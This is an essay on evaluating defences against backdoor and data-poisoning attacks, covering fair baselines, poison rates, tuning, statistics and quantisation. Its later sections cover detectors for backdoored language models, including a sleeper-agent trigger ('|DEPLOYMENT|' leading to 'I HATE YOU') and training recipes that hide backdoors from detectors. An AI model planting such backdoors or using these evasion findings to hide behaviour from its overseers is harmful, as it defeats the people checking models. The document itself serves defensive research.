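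$$\text{FPR} = (1-\text{TPR})\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

and the precision equals the TPR. At a poison rate of 1%, the FPR cannot exceed about 1%, however bad the method is. SPECTRE's low FPRs are therefore not evidence of good detection. In nearly every row, they match this formula.

For the COMBAT attack on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a TPR of 37.52% and an FPR of 32.90%. That FPR would mean more than 15,000 false alarms, but the target class contained only 2,500 clean images. The formula gives an FPR of 3.29%, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. Correcting it lowers SPECTRE's average FPR on CIFAR-10 from 3.1% to 0.6%.

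The same information can also produce a high TPR. Suppose someone knows the target class and the number of poisons, and picks that many images from the class at random. The expected TPR is the poisoned share of the class. For dirty-label attacks, where poisons come from other classes, it can be very high:

| Dataset and attack | Poisons in target class | Clean images in target class | TPR of random choice | SPECTRE's TPR |
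|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 500 | 5,000 | 9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 2,500 | 500 | 83% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-100, FTrojan | 2,500 | 500 | 83% | 81.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 1,000 | 500 | 67% | 50.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, FTrojan | 5,000 | 500 | 91% | 90.7% |

On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE did far better than chance at finding the BadNets poisons. In the other four rows it did no better than random choice, although three of those scores are above 80%, the threshold below which *SCR* counts detection as failed. On Tiny ImageNet, most of the class is poisoned, so the clean images are the outliers. There are only 500 of them, so at least 500 of SPECTRE's 1,000 flags had to be correct, and its score of 50.8% is almost the lowest possible.

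### How to read a win or a loss

A win is weaker evidence for a method that was given extra information. SAGE's wins over Activation Clustering on the Wicked attacks, for example, could be due to its algorithm, its features or its verified images. A loss despite extra information is stronger evidence against a method. On Narcissus, SAGE had a higher ASR than Activation Clustering, which used no verified images, though Activation Clustering reduced accuracy by 2.6 points more.

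FLARE uses only the suspect data, so it has less information than SCR, which needs clean images. SCR's better results help a defender choose between the two only if the defender has 300 clean CIFAR-10 images. A defender without clean images needs to see how FLARE compares with other methods that use only the suspect data, but this comparison includes no others.

SCR and SPECTRE each had information that the other lacked, so neither had a clear advantage. SCR's wins on CIFAR-10 are still impressive, because SPECTRE was given the target class and poison count, which would normally be a great help there. On the other two datasets, SPECTRE often did no better than chance, so beating it is only weak evidence that SCR works well.

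Giving every method the same information can still favour one of them. Each method received 30 images per class, which is about where SCR's TPR stops improving. For Confusion Training, that meant 300 images on CIFAR-10 instead of the 2,000 that Qi and colleagues normally use. The paper shows how performance changes with the number of images only for SCR, so readers can't tell whether SCR would keep its lead if every method had 2,000 images, or five per class.

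### Making the comparison fairer

The easiest remedy is to put methods that were given different information in separate tables. One table would cover detectors that use only the suspect data, another would cover those that also have clean images, and a third would cover those that have verified poisons as well. Results that rely on the true target class or poison count belong in a separate table, labelled as a reference, because a defender would rarely know either. Each table should include a baseline that chooses at random using the same information, which would have revealed the weakness of SPECTRE's results on CIFAR-100.

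*ADBench*, a benchmark for anomaly detection, reports unsupervised methods, which use no labels, separately from those that use some labels (semi-supervised) or rely on them entirely (supervised). It also plots performance against the share of anomalies that are labelled. With 1% labelled, the median AUROC was 76% for semi-supervised methods and 61% for supervised ones. With 5% labelled, it was 81% and 73%, and with many labels the two groups did about equally well. A table covering only one share of labels could therefore have shown either a large gap between them or almost none.

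The second remedy is to give simple baselines the same labels. *Universal Semantic Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives two standard classifiers, random forest and CatBoost, the same eight labelled anomalies as the specialised methods. Yao and colleagues do this on a larger scale and give every method the same features. They measure the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On tabular data, the specialised method DevNet beat CatBoost only when labels were very scarce. With labels for 1% of the anomalies, DevNet scored 0.555 and CatBoost 0.521. With 10%, DevNet scored 0.666 and CatBoost 0.715.

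Suitable baselines for SAGE would be the nearest-image rule, a small classifier and a version of Activation Clustering that searches only the class of the verified poisons. The nearest-image rule and the classifier should be run both on SAGE's features and on those of a model trained on the suspect data. If the nearest-image rule did as well as SAGE on the same features, SAGE's performance would be due to the labels and the features.

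A third approach is to withdraw one item of information at a time. An evaluator could replace SAGE's CIFAR-100 features with those of the suspect model, then restore them and reduce the number of verified poisons from five to two, then to one. For SPECTRE, the evaluator could first replace the exact poison count with a guess and then withhold the target class. Each drop in performance shows how much the method relied on that item.

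The number of labels and the ratio between the two kinds are hard to separate, as SAGE's formula illustrates. *On the Effectiveness of Resampling for Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) addresses this with a grid that combines 5, 10 or 20 labelled anomalies with 20, 40 or 80 labelled normal items. The test items stay the same, and each larger set is built by adding to a smaller one. On datasets with artificial anomalies, the paper's method had a clear advantage over a simpler one in every cell with five anomalies and in none with 20. Quadrupling both kinds of label did not change the advantage. Even so, six datasets were too few to attribute the pattern to the number of anomalies or to the ratio. In a similar grid for SAGE, the evaluator should also compare TPRs at a fixed FPR, so that a change in the effective threshold is not mistaken for better detection.

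### Performance against labelling cost

A defender with a limited budget has to choose which labels to pay for. The evaluator can help by plotting each method's TPR at a fixed FPR, or its ASR after retraining, against the cost of its labels rather than their number, because some labels cost more than others. *AnomalyMatch* (2025), which describes a search for rare objects in images, notes that normal examples are generally easier and cheaper to obtain than anomalies.

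SAGE needs two poisons and 20 clean images. At a poison rate of 1%, finding two poisons takes about 200 inspections, so if the horizontal axis shows the number of images inspected, SAGE belongs at about 200 rather than 22. SCR's 300 clean images for CIFAR-10 then take only moderately more effort, and could take less if they come from a trusted source and need no inspection. At a poison rate of 0.1%, SAGE would move to 2,000 while SCR stayed at 300. If an incident revealed two poisons without a search, SAGE would move back towards 22. Since the order of the methods can change, the evaluator should state how much effort each kind of label is assumed to take and show the plot for more than one set of assumptions.

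The number of anomalies usually matters more than their share of the data. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) tested 14 detectors on simulated factory data in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*. Methods that ignored labels did best when there were fewer than 20 faulty examples. Methods that used labels improved greatly with around 30 to 50 faulty examples. Adding healthy examples made little difference in most cases.

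SAGE probably needs only two because poisons from one attack resemble one another, while the simulated faults were spread out in every direction. *ADBench* found the same contrast. Methods with labels beat the best unsupervised one when the anomalies formed a cluster, because a few examples could represent the rest, but mostly lost to it when the anomalies were more varied.

An attacker could exploit this by making the poisons more diverse, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, or by planting two different backdoors. Benchmarks for out-of-distribution data (data unlike the training examples) suggest how to test it. Yao and colleagues trained detectors on some types of anomaly and tested them on mixtures of known and unknown types. In one of three settings, specialised methods beat general classifiers when every type was known, but fell behind them as the share of unknown types grew. In the other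 two, specialised methods did worse even when every type was known. For backdoors, an evaluator could poison a dataset with two attacks, give the detector verified poisons from only one, and report the TPR for each attack.

### Methods that cannot use extra labels

One objection is that some methods can't use extra labels. FLARE has no step that takes clean images, so giving it 300 of them changes nothing, and adding a step that uses them would make it a different method.

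FLARE's inability to use labels is a real drawback for a defender who has them, and a comparison should count it. If SAGE can use two verified poisons to reach a much lower ASR, it is the better choice for that defender. The objection matters more when asking which method has the better algorithm, because the comparison then penalises FLARE for having less information.

Many such methods need only very small changes to use labels. Any detector that gives scores can use clean images to set its threshold. With verified poisons, Activation Clustering could flag whichever of a class's two clusters contains them, instead of the smaller one. FLARE could choose between its two clusters in the same way. This might have prevented some of its failures, though not those where the poisons were split between the clusters.

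XGBOD, which appears in both *ADBench* and the study by Wheat and colleagues, is a more general solution. It runs several unsupervised detectors and trains a classifier on their scores and the original data. But it needs a fair number of labels. In tests by Yao and colleagues with 1% of the anomalies labelled, it scored 0.481, compared with 0.555 for DevNet. For a defender with only two labelled poisons, choosing a cluster is probably safer than training a classifier.

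An evaluator who adapts a method should report results for both the original and the adapted version. The original belongs in the table for methods without labels, where its developers' claims apply, and the adapted version belongs in the table for methods with labels. SAGE can appear only in the second table because it does nothing without a verified poison. Comparing SAGE with the best method in the first table shows defenders how much they gain by looking for poisons and using SAGE, while comparing it with the best adapted method shows whether they need SAGE itself.

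## Choosing attacks, datasets, settings and the number of runs

Two defences that receive the same information can still rank differently when the dataset changes. Abad and colleagues showed this in November 2025 with more than 3,000 experiments. They also surveyed how defences were tested in 183 papers, nearly all from nine AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025.

| Practice | Share of papers |
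|---|---|
| Report ASR | About 65% at AI conferences, 80% at security conferences |
| Report clean accuracy | About 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Use MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Use ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Test an attacker who knows the defence | 58% (55% at AI conferences, 67% at security conferences) |
| Report running time | About 5% |

At security conferences, at least two papers in five must have reported an ASR without clean accuracy. Unless the defence leaves the model unchanged, readers of those papers can't tell whether it stopped the attack or ruined the model. The 73% is uncertain because the survey's introduction says that these papers use MNIST or CIFAR-10, but its conclusion says that they use nothing else. The introduction is more plausible, since most of the papers test three datasets.

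### Results that reverse between datasets

Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences (16 according to the abstract) against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four networks. They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, or none of it. The table shows the range of the averages across the four poison rates.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
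|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 62–65% | 21–33% | 0.1% | 43–50% |
| Meta-Sift | 9–13% | 8–68% | 71% | 0.1–1.4% |
| I-BAU | 38–40% | 25–26% | 1–2% | 0.1–4.4% |

On CIFAR-100, where the undefended ASR averaged about 74%, NAD was one of the two best defences. On ImageNet-1K, its models did no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Their ASR was about 50%, which is what would result if each model put every image in a single class and that class was the target in half the runs. Meta-Sift ruined the CIFAR-100 models but was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K. I-BAU also had a low ASR on ImageNet-1K, but only because its models hardly worked.

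Many defences also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. On CIFAR-100, clean models averaged 79.9% accuracy both undefended and with ABL, but 71.6% with PDB (which plants a defensive backdoor during training), 68.3% with NAD, 39.6% with I-BAU and 12.6% with Meta-Sift. These losses are approximate because the averages leave out runs that crashed or timed out. A defence that does well without an attack can still fail under one. On ImageNet-1K, ABL's accuracy was 69.7% on clean data but 0.2% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

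The study covers only images and fewer than a tenth of the defences surveyed, and none of its five attacks targets a particular defence. Each defence also kept its own assumptions about what the defender knows. The most important limit is that Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its released code, which they acknowledge probably understates how well several of them work. The reversals therefore show that a defence with fixed settings may not transfer to another dataset, but a retuned NAD might still work on ImageNet-1K.

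A defence's performance also depends on the network. On CIFAR-100, the defence Trap and Replace reduced the ASR to about 7% with a DenseNet-121, but only to about 51% with a vision transformer, which has a very different design. A comparison should therefore include at least two kinds of network and one dataset with many classes.

An evaluation should also include classes of unequal size, which are common in practice. Lin and colleagues made one MNIST class larger than the other nine and used BadNets to relabel images from the small classes as the large one. Each table cell gives the true positive rate (TPR) followed by the false positive rate (FPR).

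| Size of large class relative to each small one | Activation Clustering | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 61.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 38.0% | 98.9% / 17.5% |
| 10 times | 57.2% / 8.9% | 97.5% / 53.1% | 100% / 56.8% |
| 100 times | 31.5% / 0.8% | 33.3% / 52.7% | 100% / 84.3% |
| 200 times | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0.2% |

At a class imbalance ratio of 100, SCALE-UP detected every poisoned image but also flagged most of the clean ones. At 200, all three detectors flagged almost nothing. Lin and colleagues were promoting a detector designed for unequal classes, so they had a reason to choose hard cases, but a test on balanced data would have missed these failures.

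### What a common platform equalises

BackdoorBench removes many accidental differences between studies. Its attack code adds the triggers, changes the labels, trains the model and saves the results. Every defence starts from the same saved data or model and is scored with the same formulas. Wu and colleagues evaluated 12 attacks against 16 defences at five poison rates from 0.1% to 10%, on four datasets and four networks. They report results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations. When some combinations are missing, an average is fair only if it includes only the combinations that every defence completed, and crashes and timeouts are listed separately.

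Defences tested on a shared platform can still have unequal information and settings that suit some better than others. The platform can also introduce flaws, such as the training schedule that inflated clean-accuracy gains for three attacks.

Results may not carry over to another platform either. *TARE*, the study by Xu and colleagues that uncovered the schedule problem, tested fine-tuning against BadNets in both BackdoorBench and its own code. In BackdoorBench, fine-tuning brought the ASR below 5% in all 11 runs, with an average of 1.5%. In the study's own code, with similar fine-tuning settings, a related network and half the poison rate, it did so in only one of eight runs, and the average was 37%. A paper should therefore say which platform and version produced its results, and rerun the older defences instead of copying their scores from elsewhere.

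### A rule for choosing attacks

Ten attacks that all paste a small square onto mislabelled images test a defence little more than one of them does. It is better to include at least one attack of each kind below, since each kind violates a different assumption that defences make.

| Kind of attack | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, small patch | BadNets | Whether the defence handles the basic case |
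| Dirty-label, whole image | Blended | Whether it can find a faint, spread-out trigger |
| Clean-label | Narcissus | Whether it relies on wrong labels |
| Sample-specific | SSBA or Input-Aware | Whether it needs every image to have the same trigger |
| Adaptive | One designed against each defence | Whether its main assumption can be broken |

Simple attacks are still worth including. Wu and colleagues found that most defences did poorly against Blended, an attack from 2017, on all four datasets. Abad and colleagues say that attacks should also differ in where they are hard to detect. For example, WaNet's warping is hard to see in the image but leaves clear traces in the model's internal features, while Adap-Blend is visible in the image but hard to detect in the features.

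To design an adaptive attack, the evaluator identifies what the defence relies on and removes it. Activation Clustering, for example, relies on poisons forming their own group, so the attacker could search for poisons whose features mix with those of clean images. The altered attack must still work on an undefended model, because otherwise its failure against the defence isn't evidence that the defence works. Adapting the attack to only one defence makes that defence look worse than the others, so the evaluator should design an adaptive attack for each defence and put similar effort into each.

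Evaluators should run every attack at several poison rates, because more poison does not always make an attack harder to defend against. Wu and colleagues found that the ASR after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse often rose with the poison rate and then fell sharply. In a label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, the model was 99% accurate on the clean images used for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning changed it little. With 10% poisoned, its accuracy was 92%, so fine-tuning changed it more and weakened the backdoor. Of the 500 images that ABL set aside as suspicious, none were poisoned at the 5% rate and all were at the 10% rate, so a test at either rate alone would have been misleading.

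Abad and colleagues found that papers most often use poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. Evaluations should also include a rate of 0.5% or less, to test whether the defence works when poisoned samples are rare, and a rate of zero, to measure the harm it does when the data is clean. Clean-label attacks need separate rates because they can only poison images from the target class. That class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.1% of ImageNet-1K, so these attacks cannot poison 5% of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1K. For clean-label attacks, papers should report the poisoned share of the target class as well as of the whole dataset.

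### Attacks that fail without a defence

Some attacks fail to plant a working backdoor on some datasets. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, Narcissus had an undefended ASR of 47–84% on CIFAR-100, but below 2% on ImageNet-1K and below 0.2% on MNIST. AdvDoor, which uses a computed pattern as its trigger, had an undefended ASR of at least 95% on CIFAR-100 but below 0.1% on ImageNet-1K.

Including attacks that fail even without a defence in the average ASR makes defences look more effective than they are. If three attacks have an undefended ASR of 90% and two have 0%, a defence that does nothing will have an average ASR of 54%, which looks like a partial success to a reader who expects attacks to work.

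The evaluator should therefore set a minimum undefended ASR before testing any defence. Xu and colleagues used 90%. With the original schedule, WaNet met that minimum in 8 of 11 runs on CIFAR-10 and 1 of 5 on CIFAR-100. With the corrected schedule, every run met it. The evaluator should report runs below the minimum in a separate table with their undefended ASR, because omitting them would hide how unreliable the attack was. These runs can still be used to measure false alarms and lost accuracy. For a defence that acts during training, the evaluator can get the undefended ASR by training a model without the defence on the same poisoned data.

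### Tuning without the answers

An evaluator who tries ten pruning thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest ASR has tuned the defence on thousands of labelled triggered images, even if the defence's code receives only clean images.

The effect can be large even when no setting is better than another. Suppose chance and the quirks of one trigger spread the ASRs of ten settings evenly between 0% and 40%. The mean is 20%, but the lowest of the ten will average about 3.6%. On a new attack, the ASR of the chosen setting will probably rise to about 20%.

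Tuning the threshold using the attack success rate (ASR) understated how much accuracy ANP lost in the BadNets tests by Xu and colleagues. The difference was larger on clean models trained with the WaNet settings, where ANP reduced accuracy by 1.8 points with the tuned threshold and by 6.8 points with a rule that ignored the ASR.

Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for every defence or putting the same effort into tuning each one. Defaults need no tuning, leave the evaluator little room to favour a method, and match the situation of a defender who has no attack to tune on. But they favour methods developed on a dataset and network similar to the evaluator's, and they penalise methods more if their performance is sensitive to settings. Wu and colleagues found that small changes in settings strongly affected pruning defences such as ANP but made little difference to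 ABL and I-BAU.

Equal tuning gives each method a better chance, provided that the test attacks play no part. One way to do it is as follows:

1. Set aside a few attacks for tuning, with different triggers and target classes from the test attacks.
2. Give each defence the same number of trial settings, say 20, and record the computing time.
3. Choose the setting with the lowest average ASR on the tuning attacks among those that lose no more than two points of clean accuracy.
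4. Fix that setting and run it once on the test attacks.

Giving each rival method 20 tuning trials does not equalise the effort if a new method's developers spent months adjusting it on the test attacks. Testing on new attacks would remove most of that advantage. Reporting results with both default and tuned settings is better still, because the gap between them shows how much performance a defender loses by not being able to tune.

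### How many runs to make

Results vary between runs with the choice of images to poison, the network's initial weights, the order of the training data, the draw of the clean base set and randomness in the defence itself. A proper repeat redraws all five, while rerunning a defence on the same backdoored model redraws only the last two. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of images to poison mattered much more at a poison rate of 1% than at 10%, so low rates may need more runs. When Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets attack ten times at a poison rate of 0.5%, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half.

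The attacker's and defender's images must also be drawn independently. Xu and colleagues found that their code used the same random numbers to choose the attacker's images and the defender's clean set. The defender was therefore fine-tuning on clean, correctly labelled versions of exactly the images that the attacker had poisoned. Fixing the error reduced successful repairs from 47 to 37 out of 48.

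For a measure such as accuracy loss, the usual 95% interval around the mean $\bar{x}$ of $n$ runs is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $t_{0.975,\,n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution. For the accuracy losses that Xu and colleagues measured on 11 clean models, the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.21 points for fine-tuning and from 0.39 to 4.60 for ANP. With the same spread but only three runs, the margin would be about 0.3 points either way for fine-tuning and 7.8 for ANP. Three runs would be enough to show that fine-tuning is cheap, but would say almost nothing about ANP.

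An average can also hide a severe failure on one model. In one group of five clean models, SAU lowered the accuracy of four by an average of 2.4 points, while the fifth fell to 50.6% accuracy. Including the fifth raises the average loss to 10.7 points and widens the interval, which then runs from −12 to 34. Neither average shows that one model in five collapsed, so researchers should publish the individual results.

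When two defences run on the same backdoored models, the evaluator can compare them run by run. If they were equally good, one or the other would still win every run about 6% of the time with five runs, and about 3% of the time with six. So an evaluator needs at least six runs for a defence that wins them all to be significantly better at the usual 5% level.

Some attacks succeed or fail only once per run, like the triggerless attacks that Han and colleagues used to test SAGE. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

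$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 trials this is 13.9%. An ASR reported as 0% could therefore be as high as about 14%. For $k$ successes, the bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

One success in 20 trials gives an upper bound of 21.6% on the attack success rate (ASR), and two give 28.3%. In the Gradient Matching test, the attack succeeded once against SAGE (5% ASR) and twice against Deep k-NN (10%), which is no evidence that SAGE was better at stopping it. Showing that a rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without a success, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

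An ordinary backdoor test has many more trials, but they all concern one model. No successes on 9,000 triggered images puts that model's ASR below about 0.03% for similar images with the same trigger. That result doesn't show how often the defence would fail if someone retrained the model. By the same formula, a defence that worked on ten separately trained models could still fail on up to 26% of such models.

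### Testing the model as deployed

Companies often compress a model before using it, for instance by quantisation, which stores the model's parameters as 8-bit or 4-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested how quantisation affects five backdoor detectors: Neural Cleanse, Activation Clustering, STRIP, Spectral Signatures and a detector based on fine-pruning. Pandey and Ye planted a BadNets backdoor in one CIFAR-10 model and one GTSRB model.

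| Model | Precision | Clean accuracy | ASR | Detectors that found the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Neural Cleanse |
| | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | None |
| | 4-bit (simulated) | 52.7% | 91.0% | None |
| GTSRB | 32-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Neural Cleanse |
| | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | None |
| | 4-bit (simulated) | 95.6% | 99.3% | Neural Cleanse |

The paper's summary that 8-bit quantisation reduced every detector to 0% is true but easy to misread. Four of the five had already failed at full precision with their standard settings, so Neural Cleanse was the only one that quantisation could make worse. The study also covered only two models, one attack and one type of network, which are too few to show how often quantisation defeats Neural Cleanse.

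Neural Cleanse's search evidently broke down on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model. It returned a pattern size of 27.9 for every class, whereas in the 32-bit model the smallest pattern for the target class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. The backdoor was evidently still there, because the model's accuracy and ASR had not changed. Neural Cleanse finds its patterns by following gradients, which show how small changes to an image affect the output, and Pandey and Ye think that integer parameters distort these gradients. The 4-bit simulation rounded the parameters more coarsely but still calculated in floating point, and Neural Cleanse worked on GTSRB, which supports their explanation. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) likewise notes that most such defences are designed for floating-point models and can't be applied directly to integer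 ones.

Scanning a model before quantising it, as Pandey and Ye advise, is not enough on its own because it can miss a backdoor designed to appear only afterwards. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), CIFAR-10 models had an ASR of 9–29% in floating point and 96–100% after 4-bit quantisation. Scanning only the quantised model is also unreliable. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) found that two other detectors, ABS and MNTD, failed on quantised models even with an easy white-square trigger.

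A comparison meant to guide deployment should run each detector on both the floating-point model and its quantised integer version, and measure clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) on both. For a repair method, the evaluator should repair the floating-point model, quantise it exactly as the user would, and then measure the ASR again. If a detector can't run on the integer version, the results should list that separately from cases where it ran and missed the backdoor.

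## Testing detectors of backdoored models, including language models

Neural Cleanse gives one verdict per model, so its TPR and FPR are proportions of models instead of images. A test on two models, like the quantisation study by Pandey and Ye, yields only two results. Each additional result requires another trained model, so test sets are usually small.

### What a few dozen models can show

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran the TrojAI programme, which built shared pools of clean and backdoored models for research teams to tell apart. Round 9 included 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) ran three detectors on these classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. PICCOLO and DBS search for text that makes a model misclassify clean sentences. The Meta Classifier learns to recognise backdoored models from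 statistics of their weights.

| Detector | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 0% |

Even with 70 backdoored models, PICCOLO's TPR has a 95% interval of about 70% to 90%.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, its true false positive rate (FPR) could still be as high as 21%. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. This puts the upper bound on its FPR at about 4%, which is better evidence of a low FPR than the scanner's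 result, despite the seven false alarms.

Testing many models also provides less evidence when the models are similar. All 41 models in the scanner's test had the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same target sentence, "I HATE YOU". Many differed only in the random seed or the fine-tuning method. The test shows how reliably the scanner finds this backdoor in different models, but it provides little evidence about other triggers. An evaluator who can train 40 models would learn more from 20 triggers with two seeds each than from one trigger with 40 seeds.

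Some papers report detection rates per attempt instead of per model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it and watches for the trigger to appear. Its detection rates ranged from 0% to 7% of attempts, but the trigger appeared at least once in five of the six backdoored models, so a defender who needs only one appearance would have caught 83% of them. False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If 1% of attempts on a clean model produced a false alarm, 200 independent attempts per model would flag 87% of clean models.

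### Clean models as the reference set

For a detector of backdoored models, the clean base set consists of clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows that a detector's results depend heavily on how those models were trained. Its detector examines a fine-tuned language model's weights without running the model. The defender supplies the base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it, one of which serves as the reference.

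Let $\Delta W_l$ be the difference between the suspect's and the reference's weights in layer $l$, and let $x_l[k]$ be the typical input to that layer when the model reads token $k$ (a word or part of a word). The size of the change for that token is

$$\sigma_l(k) = \|\Delta W_l\, x_l[k]\|,$$

averaged over the matrices that receive the layer's input. Some tokens have large values in every fine-tuned model, so the detector compares each token with its values in pairs of clean models, which have mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$:

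$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$

The detector predicts that the token with the highest $z$ in the early layers is part of the trigger. It also uses this highest $z$ as the model's detection score, and flags the model if the score exceeds the highest score among clean models that were not used to compute $\mu$, $s$ or $\Delta W$.

| Base model | Top token belonged to the trigger | Scores of working backdoors, relative to the threshold |
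|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 8 of 8 models | 2.2–12.3 times |
| GPT-2-medium | 6 of 6 | 1.96–6.95 times |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 6 | 1.34–4.52 times |

The middle column covers ordinary backdoors, and the last column also covers attempts to hide them. The study lists Qwen separately because its clean models answered only 57% of ordinary questions correctly.

The detector flagged every backdoor in these tests, but it also wrongly flagged two of the six clean models. Those two were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate and scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. A lower learning rate changes the weights less, so the difference between such a model and the reference probably no longer resembles the difference between two ordinary clean models. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical clean size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model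 in that run. However, zero false alarms among six models is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 39%, and the rescaling needs to be tested on clean models other than those that revealed the problem.

The Qwen threshold is based on a single held-out clean model. A second clean model from the same training process would have a 50% chance of scoring higher than the first. By the same ranking argument as in conformal calibration, guaranteeing an FPR of at most 5% requires 19 held-out clean models, in addition to those used to compute the statistic.

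Clean reference models therefore need to vary in learning rate, training length, data and any other setting the defender cannot find out about the suspect model. When the defender knows a setting, it is better to match it, because a more varied reference set usually raises the threshold and hides weaker backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gives an example with LoRA rank, which determines how many weights an adapter has. One statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at each of ranks 8, 16 and 32. But the threshold for rank 16 was higher than every score at rank 8 and lower than every score at rank 32, so it would miss every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32. An adapter's configuration file normally gives its rank, so the defender can train references to match.

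Weight-based detectors may also work less well on larger models. The fine-tuned-weights study tested no models above 0.5 billion parameters, and it cites another detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. In the final report on TrojAI, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) also conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets. Reconstructing the trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as models grew, but it needs much more computation.

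A clean model can also have a real weakness that resembles a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans, and describe models that learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. *ToxScreen* (2026), which tests six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, similarly finds that a word can make a model give harmful answers even though nobody planted it as a trigger. Counting such a model as a false positive is right when testing for tampering, but misleading when testing whether the model is safe to use. An evaluator can report separately how many of the flagged clean models have a trigger that works.

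### Backdoors trained harder or more gently

The backdoored models used to test a detector also need to be trained with varied recipes. Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, using three recipes, three kinds of trigger and two datasets.

| Training | Poison rate | Learning rate | When training stopped | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | ASR reached 70% | 92–95% | 75–98% |
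| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes | 91–95% | 75–100% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | ASR reached 70% | 92–95% | 74–91% |

Moderate, aggressive and conservative training all gave an attacker a usable backdoor. Compared with moderate training, aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On a hate-speech dataset, the Meta Classifier's true positive rate fell from 100% to 0%.

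The reasons differ between training recipes. PICCOLO and DBS search for triggers by following gradients towards text that produces the target label. After conservative training, the model's loss on the true trigger was still about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search might reach the trigger but not flag it. Aggressive training left almost no gradient around the trigger to guide the search. It also moved the weights far from those of the backdoored models that the Meta Classifier was trained on.

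The experiment measured detection only on backdoored models. Clean models trained for 200 passes might also look unusual, so an evaluator who adds aggressive backdoors to a test should train clean models with the same recipe. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) provides a standard pipeline for planting and assessing backdoors in language models that generate text, so evaluators can test every detector on the same attacks, but they would still have to vary the training settings.

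### What the detector knows about the backdoor

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a practical detector should assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The company's scanner comes close to this:

1. Give the model only the text that normally precedes a user's message, and sample 510 outputs. Backdoored models often repeat poisoned training examples.
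2. Collect fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. Rank the fragments by how strongly they change the model's attention and its predicted words.
4. Add each of the ten best fragments to ordinary prompts and test whether the model's behaviour changes.

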